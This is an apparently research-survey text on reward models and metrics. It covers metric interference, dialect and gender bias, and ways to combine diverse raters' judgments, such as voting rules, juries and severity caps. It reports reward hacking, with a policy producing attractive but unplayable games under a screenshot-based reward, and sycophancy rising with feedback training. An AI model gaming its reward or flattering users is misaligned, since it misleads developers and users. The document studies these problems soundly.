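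For English to Chinese, picking translations with the learned metric COMET-22 raised the average COMET-22 score from 87.2 to 88.4. A related metric, xCOMET, also rose, from 87.3 to about 88, but character overlap with the reference fell from 43.2 to 39.8. A drop in overlap needn't mean a worse translation, so the researchers also compared COMET-22 with human scores. They found the same distortion, with COMET-22 giving higher scores to translations it had helped pick than to others that people considered equally good.

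Interference also occurs when a metric influences training. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Each resulting model scored best on the metric used to choose its data. But most metrics scored all three models above one trained on random examples, so the improvement was probably real even if its size was uncertain. The researchers expect interference to be stronger when a metric is used to pick outputs directly than when it influences them through training.

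The PrefBERT comparison may have the same problem. GPT-4 supplied some of the scores used to train PrefBERT and then judged the policies, so its high rating of the PrefBERT policy may partly reflect its own scoring preferences. This makes the human ratings more valuable, even though there are few of them.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, asked human raters to mark errors in translations chosen from 128 candidates using various metrics. The raters generally found these translations no better than the model's ordinary output, and significantly worse in four cases, although other learned metrics had scored them as better. Using a combination of several metrics did yield better translations, perhaps because an error that raises the score on one metric often doesn't raise it on the others.

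Picking with a single metric also changed the kinds of error. For most language pairs, translations became less accurate, while in widely spoken languages they generally became more fluent. Chinese user reviews translated into English show the trade clearly. The table gives the average number of points that raters deducted per segment:

| Type of error | Ordinary output | Picked by the metric MetricX |
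|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 |
| Other | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 |

In one case, a customer phoned to ask whether an item had shipped, and the seller said it hadn't yet but could go out that afternoon. MetricX and a version of xCOMET both picked a fluent but false translation in which the seller didn't have the item in stock. The rater deducted 10 points for accuracy, but xCOMET gave the translation a perfect 1.000. These metrics treated the error as a near miss or no error at all, though it would mislead anyone who relied on the translation.

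Kovacs and colleagues think that reinforcement learning may have similar problems, since reward models and evaluation metrics learn from similar data. Their experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether a policy trained on MetricX would favor fluent but inaccurate translations.

### Which mistakes remain after training?

Most studies that train one model on several rewards measure overall quality and don't record which mistakes remain. Gulluk and colleagues trained three models on their distance rewards and on an exact-match reward. The distance rewards improved scores on three general measures of report quality, with average relative gains of about 4% to 8% over the alternatives. But these rewards used the encoder all-mpnet-base, which had trouble telling opposite opinions apart in the tests of embeddings. The general scores don't show whether the improved reports confuse "pneumothorax"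 with "no pneumothorax" more or less often than before, which a hospital would want to know.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, compared rewards for a model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. One reward measured how many words the model's reasoning shared with a reference explanation written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another used a database of medical facts to measure how many of the concepts needed for the answer appeared in the reasoning. The second worked better in combination with a reward for the final answer. Kansal and Jha conclude that rewarding similarity encourages a model to imitate the look of an explanation.

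The final reward can score a near miss above a correct answer. A correct answer earns 0.1 and an incorrect one loses 1, but the reasoning earns up to 1.5 more for mentioning the required concepts. A wrong answer that mentions all of them therefore scores 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none scores 0.1. The formula checks only whether the concepts appear, so reasoning that a drug causes a disease can earn as much as reasoning that it treats the disease. The model's accuracy improved, but that doesn't show whether its remaining errors became more or less dangerous.

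Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues did count the errors left by different rewards, though in a simulation without a language model. Their central quantity is the sensitivity of a reward R to a type of error e:

sensitivity = | average R of outputs with e − average R of outputs without e |

If the sensitivity is zero, outputs with the error have the same average advantage as outputs without it. Training then does not systematically remove the error, though the error may disappear by chance or along with another error that the reward penalizes.

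The simulated policy consisted of two probabilities, which started at 30% for using a wrong filter, like "Female" for "F", and 20% for combining tables wrongly. Its training used GRPO with a reward that checked only the query's result. When the table errors never affected the result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps, while the rate of wrong filters had fallen to 0.4%. Total accuracy, as measured by the reward, would have looked almost perfect.

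In another version, 30% of the table errors did affect the result. By step 500, the result-only reward had reduced the rate of table errors to 5.4%. The rate fell to 2.1% with a reward that gave half its weight to the result and a quarter to each of the two error detectors, or to 3.3% when the detectors were often wrong. An unreliable detector can therefore still help if it covers a mistake that the main reward misses.

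The definition has a weakness as a guide to near misses because it discards the sign of the difference. Suppose a policy gives the correct tablet answer and outputs A, B and C with equal probability. Under word overlap, the outputs without a tenfold overdose have an average reward of 0.57, and the overdose has 0.86. The sensitivity of 0.29 looks good, but the reward favors the overdose. A developer who uses this measure should keep the sign.

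*CogEvol* offers the best evidence from real models. An earlier version of its reward scored pages only on how they looked in screenshots, and the policy learned to make attractive games that nobody could play. The team then added the browser test and the zero for dead pages, and repeated the training of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same starting point on the same data. The score for games had fallen by 12.1 points under the old reward and rose by 5.8 under the new one.

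They also compared 27-billion-parameter models trained with the two rewards:

| Measure | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Games (0–100) | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| Code exercises (0–100) | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| All types of page (0–100) | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| Outside test of page structure | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Pages without browser errors, out of 127 | 116 | 123 |

The first three rows come from the new reward itself, so metric interference may exaggerate the improvement. The two models score almost equally on the outside test, which compares each page's structure with an expert-approved ideal. A developer who saw only those scores, or only the average over all page types, could easily miss that one model's games were mostly broken. A programming teacher might even prefer the old model, which did better on code exercises.

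The team also tested pages by hand, 24 from a build that used the old reward and 30 from the final model. The share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10%, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the samples were small. Four of the 30 new pages still mixed languages, a defect that the reward doesn't penalize. A student who reads only one of the languages may find that as bad as a broken button.

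## Which groups' priorities do existing reward models favor?

A mistake that a grader overlooks may trouble some people far more than others. Suppose that a reward model gives lower scores to answers in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A policy trained on those scores may or may not write less of it, since the policy may rarely have written it anyway. Even if it does write less, the speakers may or may not be worse off, because some of them may want a chatbot to answer in mainstream English. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that the scores are biased, that the trained policy inherits the bias, and that the group gains or loses as a result, and most of the existing evidence concerns scores.

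### Comparing rewards with survey answers

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The opinions come from OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. One of its 493 questions asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The four possible answers run from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". A reward model scores each answer, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

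Elle treats these shares as the reward model's opinions and measures how far they are from the shares of a group's members who chose each answer. For ordered answers, she uses the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest total movement along the scale that turns one set of shares into the other. With N possible answers, the alignment between a reward model and a group is the average of 1 − W/(N − 1) over all questions. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible one.

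The level of alignment depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, a second dataset of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, and a Friedman test, which checks whether the groups' ranks differ by more than chance, gave p < 0.001.

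The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and supporters of minor parties also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The rankings were most consistent across models for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.30).

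Survey questions like these have no correct answer, so the results show whose opinions the rewards resemble but not whose view of mistakes they share. The measure also depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. In an invented example, two groups answer the question about robots. The four answers, in order from "definitely happen" down, are chosen by 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% of group P and by 10%, 40%, 35% and 15% of group Q.

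| Rewards for the four answers | Alignment with P | Alignment with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Halving the rewards raises alignment with both P and Q, although GRPO would produce the same updates from either set of rewards. A reward model that scored all four answers equally would match Q better than P, because Q's members are more evenly divided. Some of the agreement among the seven models could therefore reflect which groups are most divided, rather than a shared lean toward those groups' opinions. Comparing each group's answers with an even split would show how much of the agreement this explains.

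Elle also tried to steer the reward models by naming a group in the prompt, for instance telling the model to answer as if it lived in the South. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and most models matched the groups better without the added text. Most of the seven models date from 2023, and Elle ran them between March and November 2024, so newer models may respond better to such prompts or match other groups.

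The same study also tested reward models for stereotyping of the people a text describes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim flee from the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores three answers about who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. One reward model, Beaver, never scored this kind of answer highest, while two others tended to favor it. The models didn't share one pattern of stereotyping, but all of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

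### When a dialect feature counts as an error

Speakers of African American Language can leave out "is" where mainstream English requires it, as in "the clinic open today". If the reference answer is "the clinic is open today", this sentence contains four of its five words, and so does "the clinic is closed today". A grader that scores answers by the share of the reference's words they contain therefore gives a correct answer in African American Language the same score as a false answer in mainstream English.

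A learned metric can make the same mistake if missing words and unusual spellings in its training data come mostly from careless answers, because it will learn to mark them down everywhere. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, and suggest that this partly explains their results.

Researchers tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Software rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language, using rules for grammar and pronunciation that speakers had checked in earlier work. Every reward model then picked the better answer less often, with an average drop of 4 percentage points and a maximum of 7. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above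 an answer that revealed the PIN. It reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The researchers also compared the scores of the same text in both dialects. Cohen's d expresses the average difference in standard deviations, and in this table a positive value means that mainstream English scored higher:

| Texts compared | Range of d across 17 reward models |
|---|---|
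| Answers rewritten by software | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Texts written or translated by people | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Answers to a prompt in African American Language | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Answers to a prompt in mainstream English | 0.39 to 0.96 |

All 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American Language. But this result relies on software translations, which linguistics students rated only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. One translated answer has "uploat" for "upload", so the reward models may have been penalizing rare spellings.

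When the texts were written by people, the models no longer consistently favored one dialect. Six scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. This comparison also has weaknesses, because most of the texts were tweets and had no prompt, unlike the material that reward models usually score. The safest conclusion is that reward models judge answers less accurately when dialect features appear. It remains uncertain whether they give lower scores to the dialect as people actually write it.

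### Masculine and feminine forms in translation

Translation metrics offer a cleaner test, because changing a single word ending can change a person's gender and nothing else. The English word "academic", for example, has a masculine and a feminine form in Italian. If the English sentence doesn't reveal the person's gender, both translations are correct and should get the same score. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 metrics on professional translations into eight languages, and most scored the masculine version higher. The gaps were small but could matter when a developer sets a threshold. In Italian, requiring a score of at least 0.8 on the metric CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine sentences as training data but only 63% of the feminine ones.

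The metrics also made real errors. When the sentence did reveal the person's gender, one version of xCOMET scored the wrong form at least as high as the right one in 10% of cases, and did so 1.8 times as often for women as for men. When only the previous sentence revealed it, the ratio was 4.5. An editor might call a wrong masculine ending a mild mistake because it takes seconds to correct, but a woman described as a man in her own biography may consider it a serious one.

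Ramos and colleagues built their token rewards from xCOMET, so this lean could in principle pass into a translation model. Zaranis and colleagues didn't train one, but they did use two metrics to choose among 50 candidate translations of sentences that left gender open. They counted how often the output matched the feminine and the masculine reference, and took the difference:

| How the translation was chosen | Feminine minus masculine matches |
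|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step, no metric | −45.7 |
| CometKiwi 22 | −46.8 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.5 |

Most of the imbalance came from the translation model. CometKiwi 23 XXL reduced it slightly, although it had favored masculine forms more strongly than CometKiwi 22 when scoring the professional translations. A preference for masculine forms in the scores therefore didn't predict whether the imbalance in the output would grow or shrink.

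### Raters or the base model?

A reward model's priorities can depend on the language model it was built from, as well as on the people who supplied the ratings. Developers usually start from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show the effect of that choice in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success". The differences were medium-sized (d of about 0.4).

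To separate the two influences, the researchers trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same preference data with the same settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Two reward models that another team trained with a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs.

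*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) instead points to training data as the main cause of a different kind of bias. It measures how scores change when a short prefix mentions a race or gender. Reward models built on different language models had similar biases after training on the same data. The two findings are compatible if ratings mostly determine how a reward model reacts to a named group, while the base model has more influence on which values it favors. In that case, a developer could recruit a balanced panel of raters and still get a reward model whose scoring matches none of their priorities.

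### Training on one group's feedback

Two recent projects trained policies on feedback from different groups and measured what changed. Both mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a policy more likely to produce the preferred output of each pair, without a separate reward model.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants compared with White participants.

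The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers:

| Feedback compared | Quality measured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

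The differences are small, at 3.5 to 5 points out of 100, but statistically significant, so the raters did influence the policies. Replacing the individual ratings with a majority vote had a larger effect, with toxicity falling by 0.158 instead of 0.242. A developer who worries about who the raters are should worry at least as much about how the software combines their ratings.

Group membership was also a weak predictor of how a given person would rate an answer. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Women disagreed among themselves about as much as men did.

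The emotional awareness scores are harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini was the judge. If Black participants have a somewhat different idea of what an emotionally aware answer is, a model that fits their idea could score lower because its answers differ from what GPT-4o-mini rates as emotionally aware, not because they lack awareness.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, found larger effects with a design that makes group differences as clear as possible. They took Pew survey questions and had a language model turn each into a conversational query, with a reply that argues for each possible answer. For each of 13 groups, the preferred reply was the one that argued for the group's most common answer. The researchers left out questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer. They then adapted four models to each group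 in three ways and tested them on new questions. The table covers the cases where the groups' most common answers differ:

| Method | Model picks its own group's answer | Model picks another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

After DPO, the models moved toward their own group and slightly away from the others, so the training did more than make them favor popular answers. But the method treats each group as if every member chose its most common answer. If 45% of Republicans choose one answer and 40% another, every training pair for that question favors the first. The feedback in Ali and colleagues' experiment kept disagreements within groups, as ordinary ratings do, so it is probably a better guide to the size of the effect in practice.

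Neither project trained a policy on the reward models that Elle or Mire and colleagues had tested. We can therefore still only infer that a policy trained on an existing reward model would have the same lean as that model, and the results for CometKiwi are a reason for caution about that inference.

### Does the group gain anything?

A policy can learn from a group's data without representing the group better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measures how well models' answers reproduce those of a surveyed population, including its subgroups. Fine-tuning toward German culture improved the match in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. For Mexican culture, the figures were 40.8% and 48.5%. The targeted groups did no better than the rest. After the German fine-tuning, 18 of 48 comparisons improved for Germans, and the same number improved for Mexicans after the Mexican fine-tuning.

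In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the models matched every group better after DPO, but some groups gained more than others from the same amount of training data. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the gap roughly doubled. The match with women improved about three times as much as the match with men, and went from being the lower of the two to the higher.

There were also side effects on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers measured it on questions that gave no hint of the user's group and found that it changed differently for different groups. A model could become less flattering in tone while giving in to users more often on substance. A person may like a model whose answers match their politics but still be worse off if it stops correcting their mistakes.

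The most direct way to find out whether people benefit is to let them use the result. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had given feedback for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The ratings run from 0 to 100:

| Version | Chosen for the best first reply | Rating compared with the original |
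|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's feedback together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained to adapt to each person's feedback | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Training on feedback from this varied group helped, but adapting the model to each individual added only about 1.5 points. A prompt containing only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment status, did worst. Its average rating was 52, compared with 65 for the individually adapted model. Part of that gap came from shorter answers, so the comparison somewhat understates what demographic facts could contribute.

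These results are evidence against a large gain from tailoring rewards to each person or demographic group, at least for everyday conversation. But the version trained on everyone's feedback had learned from these same participants, so the experiment can't show how people outside the sample would fare, and the PRISM sample leans toward White, Western and English-speaking people. The judgments were also noisy, so a small advantage for the right kind of tailoring would be hard to detect. When participants both rated and ranked the four versions, the two methods gave the same favorite only 69% of the time.

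Highly rated answers may not benefit the user either. Kirk and colleagues found that training on feedback raised sycophancy by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and that participants rated more sycophantic answers higher than less sycophantic ones of the same length. Someone who asks about a 50 mg dose may like being told that it sounds sensible, even if it isn't.

Groups may also want something different from what outsiders would choose for them. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which speakers of African American Language described their frustration at having to switch to mainstream English to get good results from software. But they also cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used African American Language as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. A developer who responded to that frustration by rewarding answers in the user's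 own dialect could correct the bias in the scores and still give many of those speakers a chatbot they trust less.

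## How can one scale be set when people rank mistakes differently?

Suppose a developer asks people to rate the severity of mistakes made by a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. 70% of the raters are lay users and 30% are clinicians. Lay users give 8 out of 10 to an answer so full of jargon that they find it unreadable, but only 2 to an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. Clinicians, who have no trouble with the jargon, give the first answer a 2 and the second a 9.

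A grader with one near-miss scale needs a single severity for each mistake, and the order depends on how the developer combines the ratings:

| Rule | Unreadable answer | Missing interaction | Milder mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over people | 6.2 | 4.1 | Missing interaction |
| Median over people | 8 | 2 | Missing interaction |
| Average over groups | 5 | 5.5 | Unreadable answer |
| Worst rating from either group | 8 | 9 | Unreadable answer |

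The choice matters even when the combined scores are close, because if a group contains only two levels of reward, the size of the gap between them has no effect in GRPO.

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use it to choose openly how to combine people's preferences. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner. Arrow's theorem, from 1951, rules out a perfect method. If a rule turns any set of rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options based only on how people rank those two, then one person's preferences always prevail, whatever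 the others want.

### Pooling all the raters

Most developers pool everyone's choices without naming a rule for combining them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained this way ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output. The result holds when raters differ in ways the reward model has no information about, such as whether they are clinicians.

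If people compare only the two mistakes, 70% prefer the answer with the missing interaction, so its reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The gap would be the same if the clinicians had given a 3 instead of a 9.

Now add a refusal to answer. Both groups consider it worse than the unreadable answer, but clinicians still prefer it to the answer with the missing interaction. The Borda counts then depend on how many refusals are in the data:

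| Output | One refusal | Two refusals in different words |
|---|---|---|
| Missing interaction | (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.70 | (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.70 |
| Unreadable answer | (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 | (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.77 |

Adding a second, nearly identical refusal reverses the order of the other two outputs, although nobody has changed their mind about them. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble many others, but it requires a measure of the distance between outputs. If an embedding model supplies that measure, the way it measures similarity affects the ranking again.

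The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every output any score. Real reward models use the same parameters for all outputs, which can make their rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model built on fixed embeddings can score one output below another even when every rater prefers the lower-scored one.

Many developers also reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training. This leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, the answer with the missing interaction beats every alternative by 70 to 30, so it comes first however many refusals there are, and the clinicians' votes don't change the result. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a related problem in hate speech classifiers, which became overconfident on posts that annotators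 disagreed about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an invented chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on pooled preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students badly.

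Ignoring how strongly people feel has some merit, because a rule that counted intensity could let a few people with extreme views dominate. Pooled choices also rank outputs in the same order as average ratings if disagreement follows the same random pattern for every output. The medicine example does not meet that condition, because clinicians are stricter than lay users about one mistake and more lenient about the other.

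Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from choices between pairs, even with unlimited data. Protecting minorities also takes richer data. Suppose one output is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about the worse-off half would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues find that one comparison per rater can't identify that choice, but two per rater can be enough under mild conditions.

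Numerical ratings show how strongly raters feel but give them a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater honestly gives an output 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, for an average of 5. The first rater can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. But in the medicine example, the median equals the lay users' rating, so using it protects against exaggeration by ignoring the clinicians.

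In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider strategic rating a less pressing problem for reward models, since there are so many possible outputs and the result is a scoring function instead of a single winner. That seems right for anonymous crowd workers but less so for a professional body that supplies all the clinical ratings. Dai and Fleisig also caution that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and complete ballots. A reward model must score outputs that nobody has rated, so many of the theory's standards need rewriting before they apply.

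Nash learning from human feedback avoids a scale altogether by training a policy to produce outputs that people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. When preferences form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy mixes the three outputs. In one model of how people choose, the method also has the best possible guarantee against a large loss of average welfare. But when one output beats every other by majority vote, the policy produces only that one. In the medicine example, if no better answer were available, it would always leave out the interaction.

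Two years after the proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) found that developers still rarely use methods from social choice theory when they train on human feedback.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. Its software learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new item. A developer then specifies characteristics, such as gender, race or politics, for the 12 seats on a jury. The software fills the seats with matching annotators drawn at random and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of those averages.

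The researchers asked moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging whether comments were toxic. In the 16 juries they analyzed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high as among the original annotators. Replacing a standard classifier with these juries changed about 14% of the decisions. The changes fell mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose label changed and 37% of the time about the rest. The experiment tested a classifier, so it doesn't show how a policy would behave if a jury's scores were its reward.

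A jury's result can depend heavily on who sits on it. With five clinicians among 12 jurors, the average severity in the medicine example is 5.5 for the unreadable answer and 4.9 for the missing interaction. With six clinicians, the averages are 5 and 5.5, so replacing one juror reverses the order. The dispute then shifts from ratings to who gets a seat, and a developer who knows how each group votes can choose the outcome. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who seats racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that stakeholders can challenge it.

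The jurors are also only predictions, so a model of a clinician may miss an interaction that appears nowhere in the training data but that the clinician might notice. Conitzer and colleagues describe a version in which real jurors rank a set of outputs before reward model training begins. This costs more, but a clinician reads the answers.

### Separate graders for different people

The developer could instead give lay users and clinicians separate graders, and train or select a policy for each group, so that neither has to accept the other's scale. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who split up and go to different restaurants.

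When people are divided into fixed groups, members of the same group still disagree, and small groups supply little data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids fixed groups by training a set of graders whose votes match the split among people. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, about 70% of the graders should too. The graders needn't correspond to real groups, because many mixtures of opinion can produce the same percentages.

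Recent tests suggest that reward models adapt poorly to individual needs. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave 24 reward models four responses to the same task, along with a prompt that only one of the responses suited. A prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation for teenagers. The best reward model chose the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts, and the responses differed mostly in style, so the test provides little evidence about severe mistakes. But it suggests that a developer can't rely on a general reward model to follow a group's priorities just because the prompt states them.

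*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from 2,830 users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Each question has two responses, one that meets the user's criteria and one written to avoid them. Gemini-3-Flash did best, choosing the response that met the criteria in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Five reward models fine-tuned for personalization did so in 49% to 68% of cases.

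Even the 76% may overstate how well the models personalize. The main test gave general models no information about the user, because adding the user's raw history made them less accurate. Human raters also found the responses that met the criteria somewhat more helpful in general (about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.4), so a model could do better than chance by recognizing general quality. Turning the user's history into an explicit list of criteria worked better than supplying it raw, and often better than leaving it out.

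Ma and colleagues also trained a small policy with each of six reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the test and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier tests of personalization. With only six models, this is weak evidence that the test predicts behavior. In the PRISM-X experiment, where people rated the trained models directly, adapting to each person likewise added little to pooled training.

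A more basic problem is that users can't always recognize a mistake. A grader that follows lay users' ratings would treat the missing interaction as mild. The policy for lay users would then learn to write clear answers that leave out interactions, and these users are the least likely to notice. Separate graders make more sense for qualities like tone and length, where users can judge for themselves and bear the consequences.

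### Capping credit for severe mistakes

A severity cap limits the reward for any answer containing a mistake that an affected group calls severe. The developer sets a severity threshold, say 9 out of 10, and a maximum reward, say 0.2. An answer that leaves out the interaction then earns at most 0.2, no matter how readable it is or how many lay users like it.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes something similar for safety labels. The researchers extracted rules that predict when annotators will call a text unsafe. Most demographic groups had rules that picked out texts the group considered unsafe but the majority had labeled safe. If these rules are added to the majority's, a text is treated as unsafe when it matches any group's rules.

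Siththaranjan and colleagues get a comparable effect without knowing who belongs to which group. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output, and they grade the output by a point near the bottom of that range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of cases. Grading by the low point cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The researchers measured only the scores and didn't train a policy on them.

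Caps can only lower a score, so a group that considers a mistake harmless cannot raise its score. With a threshold of 7 instead of 9, both mistakes in the medicine example are capped and may earn the same 0.2. If each of 20 groups flagged a different 5% of all mistakes, every mistake would be capped, and the grader would have almost no range left for scoring them. A cap may also encourage refusals if no group rates a refusal as severe. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore asks developers to report what a safety constraint covers, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

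The choice between averages and worst ratings may matter less for good answers than for bad ones. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse, using several rules for combining their ratings. The researchers could not conclude that different rules led to different behavior. Choosing statements by average predicted rating also raised the lowest rating in the group. In the medicine example, a clear answer that mentions the interaction would please everyone. The choice of rule affects only which failure counts as milder, so it matters most when the policy often fails.

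### Binary rewards and published weights

Giving no partial credit avoids choosing between the groups' rankings, since both mistakes earn 0. On hard prompts, though, the policy may have nothing to learn from. The groups can also disagree about which answers are correct. Clinicians might accept the answer full of jargon because everything in it is true, while lay users would say that it doesn't answer their question. A binary reward is most attractive when all groups agree on which answers are correct and the policy already succeeds fairly often.

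The developer can also score several qualities separately and publish the weights. Suppose the unreadable answer scores 1 for safety and 0 for clarity, and the answer with the missing interaction scores 0 for safety and 1 for clarity. If safety has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, the unreadable answer gets 0.6 overall and the other gets 0.4. The unreadable answer ranks higher whenever the weight on safety is above one half. A patient group that disagrees knows which weight to contest, and the developer can change it without collecting new ratings.

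Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating principles as the voters. Raters justify each ranking by saying how well the outputs satisfy principles from a fixed list. One part of the system learns to score outputs on each principle, and another learns how to combine the scores. This separates disputes about whether an answer is safe from disputes about how much safety should count.

Published weights work well only if the scores they multiply are accurate. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six dimensions of preference and found that they often struggled to capture several at once. A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another, as in the medical rubrics where extra advice made up for a wrong dose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports using a single combined score for narrow tasks in which people know how to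 trade one value against another, such as quality against cost in grocery shopping, but suggests that such trade-offs probably don't carry over to other contexts. A developer could use published weights for ordinary mistakes and a cap for the few that clarity should never offset.

### Who has standing?

All these methods require deciding whose ratings to collect. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect, and suggest that others speak for those who can't easily express a preference, such as small children. That still leaves open how much each person's view should count, and people can claim influence on quite different grounds.

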